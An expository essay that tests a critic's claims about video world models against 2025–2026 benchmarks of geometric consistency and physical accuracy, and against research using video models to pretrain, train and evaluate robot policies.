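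*Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* tests geometry more directly. It tracks objects through a clip, estimates their positions in 3D and checks whether they obey the rules of projection. For example, a car that drives from 10 m to 20 m away should halve in size on screen, according to the formula for the two balls. It also checks whether objects move consistently in 3D and whether rigid ones keep their shape. Leading generators failed in ways that common measures of visual quality did not detect.

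Newer models, however, keep geometry consistent over short stretches. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial generators that take an image and a prompt, including Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Seedance 1.5, in *WorldExam*. They estimated the geometry of each clip, projected points from one frame into a nearby frame and back, and measured how far the points landed from where they started. All seven models scored between 97 and 100 out of 100. The scenes were static and the frames close together, but the scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that video models have no usable geometry.

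### When the camera comes back

A harder test is whether a model shows the same scene when the camera looks away and then back. *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) gets the correct answers for this test from real footage of a static scene. The camera's path is changed so that it travels out for 40 steps and then returns the same way, which means the original video supplies the right picture for every step back. In a shorter version, the camera returns after 48 steps and then moves on for another 32, so a model cannot do well by staying at the starting point.

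WorldExam also includes a round trip, on which the generators with near-perfect scores on neighbouring frames got only 39 to 49 out of 100. Much of that drop comes from failing to follow directions rather than from forgetting the scene. The score is 100 × √(r × m), where r is the share of trips on which the camera got back to its starting point and m is how well the pictures match. Kling 2.5 got back on 32.5 per cent of trips and had a match of about 0.46, which gives 39. With the same match, it would have scored 68 if it had always got back. The match would probably have improved as well, since two pictures from different places ought to differ. The score therefore does not show whether a model forgot the scene or ignored the instruction to turn round.

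Four models that first build a 3D reconstruction of the starting image scored 76 to 89. But they also take an exact camera path as input, and they returned to the start on nearly every trip, so explicit geometry does not fully explain their scores.

Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *SceneMemBench* for interactive models, which let a user steer the camera. In one part of the test, six open models receive the same correct footage of a rendered scene and generate only the end of the camera's turn back, so earlier errors cannot build up. In the other part, each model generates the whole trip itself.

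Si and colleagues also distinguish between returning to a view the camera has already had and seeing the same place from a new position. This matters for Li's claim because a model can pass the test with an old view by storing frames and copying the right one, and HY-WorldPlay and Matrix-Game 3 do retrieve stored frames according to camera position. Copying is not enough for a new view, because the model has to work out how everything shifts, which depends on distance, as with the two balls. In one of the tests, which closely resembles Li's drive through the city, the camera moves forward, turns round and looks back at where it came from.

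Given the same correct footage to start from, the six open models did worse on average, on all six measures, at showing new views than at returning to old ones when both involved moving the camera. The table gives some results for whole trips, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Same scene, old view | Geometry, old view | Same scene, new view | Geometry, new view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genie 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
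| HY-WorldPlay | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Happy Oyster | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Even the best model, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, was much better at producing a recognisable place than at getting its layout right from a new angle. In some failures it switched to a different scene. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the best geometry of the open models on new views when it started from correct footage, but close to the worst when it generated the whole trip. Its weakness seems to come more from errors accumulating along the way than from an inability to use geometry.

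The whole-trip numbers are rough. They come from only 30 trips for each kind of view, and the judge was another AI model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which agreed less with people on some of the new views. Si and colleagues also tested Genie 3 rather than the newer Genie 4. But the pattern matches the controlled test, which used image comparisons instead of an AI judge.

The closest video example to Li's city is in *Geometry-Aware Rotary Position Embedding for Consistent Video World Model* (2026). The camera in an urban street turns up and to the right, then comes back. HY-WorldPlay's picture still looks plausible, but the buildings have moved, so "falls apart" can mean that the layout changes without any visible collapse. In another street, where the camera only pans left and back, the same model recovers the shop fronts accurately. These are hand-picked examples from a paper that promotes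 a rival method, so they are weak evidence of how often either result occurs.

Developers evidently think video models' handling of three-dimensional space can be improved. *Geometry Forcing* (2025) uses a network specialised in 3D to guide a video model's training, and *AlayaWorld* (2026) adds an explicit store of spatial information that keeps the layout of places consistent when the camera returns. Scenes that change while off camera are a further problem. *MemoBench* (Chen et al., 2026) tests whether a model can bring back an object in the state it should have reached by then.

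Li is right that these models lack explicit geometry, and the evidence supports calling their geometry unreliable once the camera travels far or returns from a new direction. Within a single continuous shot, the best models are much more reliable than her example suggests. Several of these tests also ignore absolute size, which an architect would need to be correct. Si and colleagues adjust the scale before they compare depths, and Yang and colleagues do the same for camera paths. A generated stairwell could do well on both tests and still be half the width that the plan requires.

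## Whether convincing video obeys physics

In the June essay, Li wrote that renderers "optimize for visual plausibility rather than physical accuracy". Part of this claim is about how developers train the models, which anyone can check against the training formula. But we need to measure the finished clips to find out whether they obey physics.

### What the training formula rewards

Most current generators learn by flow matching, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PVBench*, describe as the dominant training choice. In its simplest version, rectified flow, the developer mixes a real clip with random noise and trains the network to estimate the direction from the noise to the clip. Training tries to make the following number, the loss, as small as possible:

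L = E ‖v(z, τ, c) − (x − ε)‖², where z = (1 − τ)ε + τx

- x is a real clip, written as a long list of numbers.
- ε is random noise, a list of the same length.
- τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the clean clip.
- z is the mixture, which the network receives as input.
- c is the prompt.
- v(z, τ, c) is the network's output, its estimate of the direction.
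- x − ε is the true direction.
- ‖ ‖² squares the error in each number and adds up the squares, and E averages the result over clips, noise and values of τ.

Suppose a clip has only one number, x = 0.8, and the noise is ε = −0.4. If τ is 0.25, the network receives 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1. The true direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2, so an output of 1.0 gives a loss of 0.2² = 0.04. The program applies this direction as a correction, bit by bit, when it makes a new clip.

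The formula has no term for gravity, mass or contact, and it counts every number in the clip equally, so a small object has little effect on the total. Suppose a model is trained directly on the pixels of a 1280 × 720 frame, which has 921,600 of them. A ball 20 pixels wide covers π × 10², or about 314 pixels. If the model draws the ball in the wrong place, it gets at most 314 pixels wrong there and another 314 where the ball should be, which is about 630 pixels, or 0.07 per cent of the frame. If the ball differs from a plain background by half the brightness range, this mistake adds as much error as making the whole frame brighter by 1.3 per cent of that range, which hardly anyone would notice. Once the two positions no longer overlap, the error is the same whether the ball is 30 pixels off or 300.

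Real models train on compressed latents, where a moving ball may count for more or less than its area suggests, so this only illustrates the point.

A good counter-argument is that the misplaced ball does increase the loss, and a model can reach the lowest possible loss only by matching real footage in every respect, including where balls go. Once the colours and textures are nearly right, motion is one of the main things left to improve. In *From Words to Worlds* (2026), a Techstrong report that shares its title with Li's earlier essay, Alan Shimel writes that video models learn something about physical regularities because doing so improves their predictions. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics-IQ Verified* that using video models as world models rests on much the same assumption.

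A model can match footage without fully learning physics. Its training footage presumably includes cartoons, slow motion and stunts on wires. It can also handle common events by learning how they usually look. Shimel asks whether such a model would correctly change the outcome if a surface became frictionless or an object had a different mass, and researchers have since tested models on similar questions.

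Developers can also train or select for physics directly. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) lists several methods that reward a model for physically better motion. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* report (2026) includes results from generating several clips and keeping the one a separate reward model scores highest. Li's premise therefore fairly describes the basic training formula, but it doesn't have to stay true of models that output pixels.

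### What Veo 3 could do in 2025

Tests from 2024, such as VideoPhy and PhyGenBench, mostly relied on people or AI models to judge whether a clip looked physically sensible, and the generators they covered are long out of date. In September 2025, Wiedemer, Yuxuan Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops Veo, made a much more optimistic case in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. "Zero-shot" means nobody trained the model for the task. For each of 62 tasks, they gave Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, generated 12 clips, and judged for themselves how many had succeeded.

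Some of the physics was very good. A mirrored ball rolling through a room reflected its surroundings correctly in all 12 clips, and a glass ball correctly showed them upside down in 11. A rock released in water behaved correctly in 10 clips and a bottle cap in 7. Objects fell correctly in 6 clips set on Earth and 6 set on the Moon. In another task, a person had to retrieve a walnut from an aquarium. The person got it out with a tool in 11 clips, but something passed through the glass in 10 of them.

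Wiedemer and colleagues count any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has an ability, and a rate near 100 per cent as a sign that the ability is reliable. By that standard, Veo 3 had many physical abilities, but few were reliable. The rates are also rough, since 6 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 25 to 75 per cent. The researchers ran larger tests on seven other tasks. In one, Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, which was released about half a year earlier. None of the seven tasks tested physics, because the researchers thought existing benchmarks covered it well.

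Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before Veo receives it, so some of what looks like the video model's knowledge may come from the rewritten prompt.

### When another model marks the clips

Larger tests often use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to grade the videos. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one to grade four generators that are now old: Sora, Kling 1.6, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX-1.5. It tested each ability with about 70 prompts. The generators scored between 62 and 81 per cent on mechanics, which covered things like gravity and buoyancy, but only 34 to 39 per cent on "motion rationality", which is whether an action has its proper effect. In typical failures, a person bit into food that stayed whole, or a knife passed through an object without cutting it.

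A separate program expanded the prompts for three of the four generators, and those three mostly did better than Sora on mechanics, materials and heat. Zheng and colleagues suggested that physical laws might not be so hard for video models, and that the main difficulty might be matching the text. But the results are questionable as evidence of physical knowledge, because if the expanded prompt says that a stone sinks, a clip of a sinking stone may show only that the model can follow a description.

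*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators on 436 cases, each with an image, an instruction and five to seven questions about what should happen next. When the prompt also included a hint explaining the change, Sora 2's share of correct answers rose from 35 to 45 per cent, and the open models gained 10 to 15 points. The main score combines the share of correct answers with performance on questions about process. Seedance 2.0 scored highest of the 11 generators, with 39.8 out of 100. Veo 3.1 Fast scored 35.3, and the six open models scored between 14 and 18. These results do not measure physics alone, because the cases also cover social situations, logic and the reading of data.

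A vision-language model can also be a poor judge of motion. Wu and colleagues' judge receives four frames per second. A cup that falls from a 75 cm-high table is in the air for 0.39 seconds, so the judge gets one or two frames of the fall, too few to tell whether the cup accelerated.

Even with more frames, the judge must be able to answer questions about physics. Gao and colleagues cite a result from *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), where GPT-5.5 answered 88 per cent of questions about objects correctly but only 65 per cent of those about physics. Accuracy also depends on how specific the questions are. In *PhyMetric* (2026), Meng, Cai and colleagues had three such judges answer specific yes-or-no questions about each scene. When they replaced these with one general question about plausibility, the judges' accuracy fell to chance.

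The errors seem to inflate the generators' scores. Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model score the same physical properties they had measured with specialised software, and it gave full marks 74 per cent of the time. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.14 with human ratings, compared with 0.84 for the software's measurements. A high physics score from a general-purpose model is therefore weak evidence that a clip obeys physics.

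### Measuring the clip

Generated video can also be tested against footage of the real event. Physics-IQ, a benchmark from early 2025, consists of 66 physical experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A generator receives the start of an experiment and produces the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated and real clips. The difference between the two real runs sets a fair upper limit on a generator's score.

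Rädsch and colleagues audited this benchmark in 2026 and found that the prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos were unclear, and some of those prompts were factually wrong. In 59 videos, something other than the experiment also moved. When they fixed these problems and the scoring, about a quarter of the pairs among six generators changed order in the ranking. Even the corrected version measures similarity to a particular recording, so a ball that falls correctly but slightly to the left loses points. The score therefore doesn't isolate whether the ball obeys the law of falling.

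Gao and colleagues do not need reference footage because they check relationships that do not depend on scale. For a ball thrown at 45 degrees, the maximum height is v²/(4g) and the horizontal distance is v²/g, where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed, the gravity or the size of the picture. Software tracks the ball and measures the height and distance in pixels.

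They tested eight generators on 40 such tasks. For each task, every generator started from the same first frame and produced four clips, making 1,280 in all. A vision-language model first scores each clip from 0 to 100 on whether the required objects and events stay visible. This score makes up 15 per cent of the total and the measured physics 85 per cent, but the physics counts as zero if the visibility score is below 80. The table gives some of the totals, rounded.

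| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Cosmos 3 Super | Wan2.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water level in connected vessels | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Reflection of light | 96 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulums of different mass | 80 | 73 | 68 | 36 |
| Water level as floating ice melts | 96 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| The same, with a stone in the ice | 15 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Free fall | 30 | 26 | 35 | 23 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25 | 26 | 15 | 15 |
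| Average of all 40 tasks | 58 | 55 | 42 | 36 |

The free-fall result is the most damaging. Every clip passed the visibility check, so the ball was present and fell, but the average total across all eight generators was only 26.6. Visibility contributed between 12 and 15 of those points, which means the measured physics averaged about 14 to 17 out of 100. A ball dropped from rest should cover a quarter of the distance in the first half of the time, but the generated motion, though recognisable as falling, mostly did not follow this rule.

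In one of the two ice tasks, floating ice melts and the water level should stay the same. Seedance 2.5 got this almost exactly right. In the other, the ice contains a stone, and the level should drop as the ice melts. A 50-gram stone with a volume of 20 cm³ displaces 50 cm³ of water while the ice holds it up, but only 20 cm³ once it sinks. All eight generators scored zero on physics in this task. Seedance may have learned that melting ice doesn't change the water level, but not why. Or a constant level may be the easiest thing to generate, and happens to be correct in the first task. The high scores for connected vessels may have a similar cause.

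A low score does not always show bad physics. A total of zero means the judge gave the clips no credit even for visibility, so the generator did not stage the experiment properly. Wrong results can also earn partial credit, so a score of 58 does not mean the clips were right 58 per cent of the time. In the pendulum-length task, a pendulum four times as long as the other should have twice the period, but a clip that gave both the same period would still get about 21 out of 100 on that measure.

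The measuring software scored 97.5 on simple animations that obeyed the laws of physics, though it may make more mistakes on messier generated clips. Human judgements are not a very reliable standard for checking it. Gao and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on which clip was more physically correct in only 57 per cent of pairs. The software agreed with a human annotator on 52 per cent of pairs, and a vision-language model did so on 43 per cent.

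PVBench tests six generators on more ordinary scenes, using 600 groups of prompts, and compares physics with other qualities. Working from text alone, Seedance 2.5 scored 92 out of 100 for matching the prompt and 68 for picture quality and smoothness. It scored 52 for geometry, 56 for motion and 30 for mechanics, which includes the conservation of momentum and energy. The mechanics score was the highest of any generator. When Seedance also received a starting image, its score for matching the prompt rose to 97 and its mechanics score fell to 29.

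Wan2.1, from early 2025, scored 65 for matching the prompt and 25 for mechanics. These two generators therefore differ by 27 points in following instructions but only 5 in mechanics, as one would expect if Li's premise were right. Gao and colleagues' averages suggest faster progress, since the two strongest generators are both from 2026 and score well above the older ones. The oldest of the eight, CogVideoX-1.5, came last with 19, although its text-to-video results on mechanics had been the best of the four in VBench-2.0.

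Chen and colleagues manually set the thresholds that turn measurements into scores, so a mechanics score of 30 and a prompt score of 92 are not on the same scale. It is safer to compare generators on the same measure. Checking momentum from video also requires assuming or inferring the objects' masses.

None of these physics tests includes Google's Gemini Omni, another leading generator of 2026. *OmniVBench* (2026) gives it 71 out of 100 for making videos from reference material. In *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026), its Flash version came first of six for video quality and second overall. Neither result measures physical accuracy, and Seedance's scores on PVBench suggest that visual quality is not a reliable guide to it.

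### Changing one detail

Shimel's report highlights a figure of 52 per cent, the highest "paired score" on a causal benchmark. The figure comes from *What-If World*, in which Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested nine video generators in May. They took real frames from driving and robot-arm footage and wrote 319 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car accelerates gently or hard, and neither prompt states the outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether the two resulting clips differed in the way physics predicts.

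The top score, 51.7 per cent, belongs to xAI's Grok Imagine. Veo 3.1 got 50.9 and Seedance 2.0 got 41.8, while the four open models scored between 23 and 33. But Grok Imagine did not get 52 per cent of the pairs right. The paired score averages four pass rates:

- 49.2 per cent for showing two visibly different actions that match the prompts
- 42.6 per cent for motion that starts out the same and then diverges plausibly
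- 69.7 per cent for keeping the background the same
- 45.1 per cent for ending in the correct difference

A generator that ignored the changed detail and produced the same clip twice would presumably pass the background check every time and fail the other three, scoring 25. The open models score close to that. Grok Imagine's 45 per cent is the more useful figure for anyone who wants to use a video model to compare possible actions.

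Cai and colleagues emphasise pairs in which each clip looks fine alone but the two don't differ as they should. In their data, these pairs seem to be a fairly small part of the problem. Of the 314 cases where both clips passed every individual check, 13 per cent failed the paired physics check and 8 per cent failed the outcome check. Most failures must therefore come from pairs in which a judge could find a fault in a single clip, such as a car that never did what the prompt asked.

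The judge is less of a worry here than in some other tests because it answers specific questions about a visible difference. Its decisions matched those of human annotators 82 per cent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 84 per cent of the time. All nine generators came out before Seedance 2.5, so the best score may be higher now.

Results varied a lot depending on which detail the prompts changed. Averaged over the generators, the outcome was correct in 40 per cent of pairs when the prompts changed how hard or how far something moved, 14 per cent when they changed the friction of a surface, and 7 per cent when they changed an object's mass. Cai and colleagues think the generators respond to what is visually prominent rather than to hidden physical properties. Part of the gap could also come from the judge, since a slightly longer skid is harder to spot than a car racing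 off.

The result for mass is still striking because the test is easier than the problem with two identical cups. Here the prompt includes the information about mass, but the generators almost never produced the right motion.

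## Whether video models can train and guide robots

In the June essay, World Labs concluded that renderers' outputs "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". The half about buildings needs little testing, because a clip contains no measurements for an engineer to check. The half about robots is harder to judge, since robotics laboratories now build on video models in at least four ways:

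- **Pretraining.** A developer takes the network of a video model and retrains it to control a robot.
- **Synthetic data.** A video model generates clips of a robot at work, and another model learns from them.
- **Policy evaluation.** A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into actions. Developers run it inside generated video to estimate how often it would succeed.
- **Live planning.** While the robot works, a model predicts what will happen next and uses the prediction to choose actions.

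Li's sentence is about outputs, so it applies most directly to synthetic data and hardly at all to pretraining, where the robot may never use a finished clip.

### The argument of July 2026

On 21 July, World Labs (2026) announced that it was acquiring SceniX, a company that builds simulations for training robots. One of SceniX's founders, Yunzhu Li of Columbia University, used to be Fei-Fei Li's postdoctoral researcher. SceniX was already a Marble customer before Fei-Fei Li learned that it was his company. The investor Martin Casado interviewed them both a week later, and StationLM's *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) has the transcript.

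Casado said that most robotics companies he meets plan to use a video model, and asked how World Labs' approach differed. Yunzhu Li replied that a world for robot learning has to stay consistent over space, time, viewpoints and types of interaction. He gave the example of a robot that pushes an object forward, and the object disappears. Many video prediction models have had this problem, he said, and the robot can't learn from such a clip what it should have done.

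A robot trained in a flawed video model can learn the wrong behavior. Suppose it learns by trial and error to clear a simulated table, and the program rewards it whenever the table ends up empty. If cups sometimes vanish when the gripper touches them from the left, the robot will learn to touch them from the left.

Fei-Fei Li argued that robots need simulation to rehearse counterfactuals, as people do in their heads. These are events that haven't happened or that nobody can stage often enough. Her example was Waymo, which relies heavily on simulated driving. This is a good argument for simulation over real data alone. It also counts against ordinary text-to-video models, which cannot show what a particular motor command would have done, but not against video models that accept actions, because those can play out counterfactuals too.

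Neither of them ruled out video models. Yunzhu Li said they were improving, and that the best approach would combine physics with learning and rely more on learning as real data accumulated. He also said a simulator need not be perfect. Legged robots can walk through snow and bushes that nobody simulated precisely, provided the simulator captures the essential structure of the problem and varies everything else at random. A robot that can learn from an imperfect physics engine might also learn from an imperfect video model, depending on which errors it can tolerate.

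### From a real task to a simulation and back

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the method that SceniX developed, called real-to-sim-to-real:

1. Engineers record a real task, including the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations.
2. They rebuild it as an interactive simulation. An object's weight and friction may be uncertain, and cables bend in complicated ways, so they combine different modelling techniques according to what matters for the task.
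3. They send the same sequence of movements to the real robot and the simulated one, then compare the camera images, the motion of the objects and the outcome. A vanishing cup would show up here.
4. They vary the lighting, clutter, object positions, physical properties and camera angle to make thousands of versions of the task.
5. A policy trains in these versions. The simulator can supply exact contacts and forces, which are hard to measure on a real robot.
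6. The engineers look for conditions in which the policy fails, generate more practice there, and test the most promising versions on real hardware.

World Labs reports that policies trained this way, with no real-world training data, ran on real robots for an hour without failure or human help. In five such runs, robots routed a power cord around a refrigerator, plugged and unplugged cables, moved test tubes, and picked single markers and single pencils out of clutter. The simulation used to train the policies does start from real recordings.

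These results are impressive, particularly the cables, but World Labs reports the length of each run without the number of attempts. If a robot picked up a pencil every 20 seconds, an hour would contain 180 successes in a row, and its true failure rate would probably be below 2 per cent. If each cable took two minutes, an hour would contain only 30 successes, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. World Labs also didn't train comparable policies on generated video, so the results show that its method works but not that video would have failed.

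It also tested whether the simulation could predict how well policies do in reality, using a task in which a two-armed robot had to pass a cube from one hand to the other. Each version of a policy made 2,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones, half of each with the cube in positions outside the training range. Versions that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, and they failed in similar places in both.

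### Turning a video model into a robot controller

In June, Li cautiously conceded that a pretrained video renderer can serve as the backbone for systems that jointly predict the world and actions. She wrote that robotics labs had shown this "at least conceptually" and called it a possible bridge between renderers and planners. Researchers call such systems world action models, and some were already controlling real robots when she wrote.

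A video model needs retraining before it is ready for this job. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes a quick experiment with Google's Veo 3.1. The prompt was for a video of a robot arm pushing down a toaster's lever and then picking up an orange. The arm moved smoothly towards both in the right order, but it didn't push the lever all the way down. Its two-pronged gripper also turned into a four-fingered hand, which no motor command could make the real robot do.

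Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe how NVIDIA built DreamZero, a world action model:

1. They started with the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 that generates video from an image.
2. They added small components that let the network take in and output robot data. Its inputs are the camera images so far, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.
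3. They fine-tuned it on about 500 hours of recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. Each recording contains both video and motor commands.
4. When the robot is working, the network starts from noise and produces the next stretch of video together with the actions that go with it. On the two-armed robot, each stretch covers 48 actions, or 1.6 seconds.
5. The robot carries out the actions. Real camera images then replace the predicted frames in the model's memory, so errors in the video don't accumulate.

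The fine-tuning in step 3 uses almost the same loss as an ordinary video generator. Leaving out a weighting factor, it is

L = E ‖u(z, b, τ, h) − (x − ε, a − ε′)‖², where z = (1 − τ)ε + τx and b = (1 − τ)ε′ + τa

The new symbol a stands for the recorded actions, which have their own noise ε′ and mixture b. The new symbol h stands for the earlier images, the instruction and the joint positions. The network's output u now estimates two directions, one for the video and one for the actions, so a model that predicts the wrong actions has a higher loss even if its video is perfect.

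Ye and colleagues explain the design by splitting the joint probability in two:

p(video, actions | h) = p(video | h) × p(actions | video, h)

The first factor is ordinary video prediction, which the model has already been trained on with a huge amount of footage. The second, inverse dynamics, gives the actions that would turn the present scene into the predicted one. If a predicted video shows the gripper closing on a cup 10 cm to the left, the robot mostly has to move the gripper 10 cm to the left and close it. DreamZero learns both factors in a single network.

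### How well these robots do

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, two vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained mainly on images and text rather than video. All three trained on the same robot data, but the strongest versions of the other two had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data.

The main test used AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, in places and with objects that were new to it. On ten familiar tasks, such as folding shirts and stacking bowls, DreamZero's average progress was 62.2 per cent, compared with 27.4 for the better rival. On ten tasks it had not been trained on, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it scored 39.5 per cent, compared with 16.3. Each figure comes from 80 attempts.

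Progress scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. In a test where each model attempted 20 unfamiliar tasks twice with a single Franka arm, DreamZero's progress score was 49 per cent, but it completed the task in only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5 per cent). GR00T completed 5 (12.5 per cent) and π0.5 completed 3 (7.5 per cent).

Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video, and the robot then did what the video showed. Ye and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that better video models will make better robots. The finding also supports Li's worry, because when the video gets physics wrong, the robot acts on the error.

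*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the frames themselves matter or only the computation that produces them. It compares three models built on the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2. The first generates the future frames in full as it chooses actions. The second learns to predict video in training but leaves out future frames when the robot is working. The third, Simple-WAM, runs the video network only once, on future frames that are still pure noise, and passes the internal activations to the part that chooses actions.

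The table shows success rates in per cent for simulated tasks. Changed conditions include new lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. The last column shows results on new tasks, after the video part has trained on footage of them that contains no motor commands.

| Model | Changed conditions | Only 10 demonstrations per task | New tasks | New tasks, with footage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
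| Full future frames | 67.7 | 97.0 | 6.3 | 69.9 |
| No future frames | 53.8 | 88.5 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Simple-WAM | 79.5 | 97.2 | 10.1 | 73.6 |
| π0.5 | 84.4 | 91.5 | 9.4 | cannot use it |

Under familiar conditions, the first two models both scored about 97 per cent, within a point of each other. The differences appeared only when the conditions changed, and Simple-WAM did best of the three without producing a watchable frame.

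Real robots gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on four tasks, including stacking bowls and storing blocks, and made 30 attempts at each. When the lighting, layout or background changed, Simple-WAM succeeded 69.2 per cent of the time and the model without future frames 25.2 per cent. On a fifth task, storing objects in a given order, footage without motor commands raised Simple-WAM's success rate from 2.2 to 87.8 per cent. (This was real footage, so the result isn't evidence for training on generated clips.)

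This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' view that a robot's performance depends on the quality of its video. The two findings may be compatible if the serious mistakes, such as reaching for the wrong object, already appear in the first rough pass. In that case, a better video model would help because its first pass predicts more accurately what will happen, and refining the image afterward would add little.

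Li's claim does not hold for pretraining, and her "at least conceptually" was too cautious. Taken literally, her sentence still holds, because Simple-WAM uses a renderer's network but discards its output. This is a poor defence of her broader critique, though, because it is hard to see why the network's activations would help so much with moving objects around if it had learned only how things look.

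Several caveats apply. In the table, π0.5 performed best under changed conditions, but it had much more robot training than the others. NVIDIA's article treats the advantages of world action models as hypotheses because clean comparisons are lacking, and guesses that a hybrid will eventually win. The models also need recordings with motor commands, which Zhang and colleagues call the scarcest input for world models. To try to reduce this need, *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) first trains the part that chooses actions on video without motor commands. In *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), first-person video of people widened the range of scenes a model could handle, but the model learned how to carry out actions from robot recordings.

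Li also complained in June that almost all robot demonstrations take place in constrained laboratories, with few objects and short tasks. DreamZero's tests were broader, but its success rates are far below what a kitchen or warehouse would need. Li's complaint applies at least as well to World Labs' demonstrations with pencils and test tubes.

### Learning from generated clips

Synthetic data tests Li's claim most directly, because the robot learns from a renderer's output. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites DreamGen, a method that uses video models to produce artificial robot recordings, or "neural trajectories". These clips show a robot moving but contain no motor commands, so developers have to infer the commands, for instance with an inverse dynamics model.

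*Vid2WAM* (2026) tested a world action model that learned partly from a teacher video model. The robot had real demonstrations for six of the nine real-world tasks. For the other three, which were picking up a test tube, taking a tissue and putting a tomato in a basket, it had only starting images and material generated by the teacher. It could still pick up the transparent test tube and pull out the tissue, which is soft and changes shape. Over 20 attempts per task, the method was the best of four or close to it.

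A video model's outputs can train a robot, at least for a new task that resembles ones it has practised for real, but they may not be reliable. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a policy practises inside a video model that also predicts whether each attempt succeeded. The generated outcomes matched the real ones a little over 80 per cent of the time, so nearly one attempt in five could reinforce the wrong behaviour. Random errors mostly slow learning, but systematic ones are more dangerous because a policy that trains for long enough will learn to exploit them, as in the case of the robot that learns to touch cups from the left.

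Li's claim therefore holds for a text-to-video model that hasn't been retrained on robot footage, like the one that gave the robot four fingers. It holds only in a weaker form for a retrained model, because the clips can be useful training material, but developers still have to check the resulting policy on a real robot. World Labs also checks policies from its own simulator on real robots.

### Testing robots inside a video

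Testing a policy on real robots is slow. Yunzhu Li said that what matters in industry is how long it takes to tell a policy that works 90 per cent of the time from one that works 92 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a developer needs roughly 3,200 attempts with each policy. At a minute per attempt, testing each policy takes more than two days non-stop.

Google DeepMind tried testing robot policies in generated video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict what four cameras would see, given a starting image and a series of robot poses. The policy chooses its next movements based on the predicted images, the model predicts the result, and the loop runs for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

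The researchers used the video model to compare eight versions of a policy on five tasks, and checked its predictions in this and further tests against more than 1,600 real attempts. The model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. It also predicted which changes to a scene would do the most harm. Extra soft toys on the table mattered least, a new background mattered more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up mattered most. Some videos showed dangerous behaviour that the researchers then reproduced with real props. For instance, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly.

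A video model can rank policies well even when its predicted success rates are wrong. Suppose three policies actually succeed 80, 75 and 40 per cent of the time, and the model predicts 50, 55 and 20. Every prediction is at least 20 points too low, and the top two policies are in the wrong order. But a developer who chose the model's top policy would lose only 5 points of actual success rate. A standard measure called mean maximum rank violation accounts for the size of such errors. For each policy, it finds the others that the model put in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in actual success rate, then averages the results across policies. In this example, the average is (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or about 3.3 points.

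World Labs applies the same standard to its own simulator, writing that a useful simulation "need not match real-world success rates exactly" as long as it leads to the same decisions. Some video models already meet that standard. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a video model's predicted success rates for six policies correlated at 0.983 with the real ones over 540 evaluations. With only six policies, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.85, but that would still be useful.

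The main weakness of video models is simulating contact with objects. Choromanski and colleagues report that small objects are difficult to simulate and that new objects sometimes appear from nowhere while the gripper is working. Quevedo, Liang and Yang likewise struggled to make objects respond realistically in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), although their model reproduced arm movements accurately and preserved the ranking of policies. Developers can't correct for the errors by adding a fixed amount, because the errors don't always go in the same direction. Veo's predictions were too pessimistic, while those of the model in *BridgeV2W* (2026) were too optimistic, showing successful grasps where a slightly misplaced gripper would have failed.

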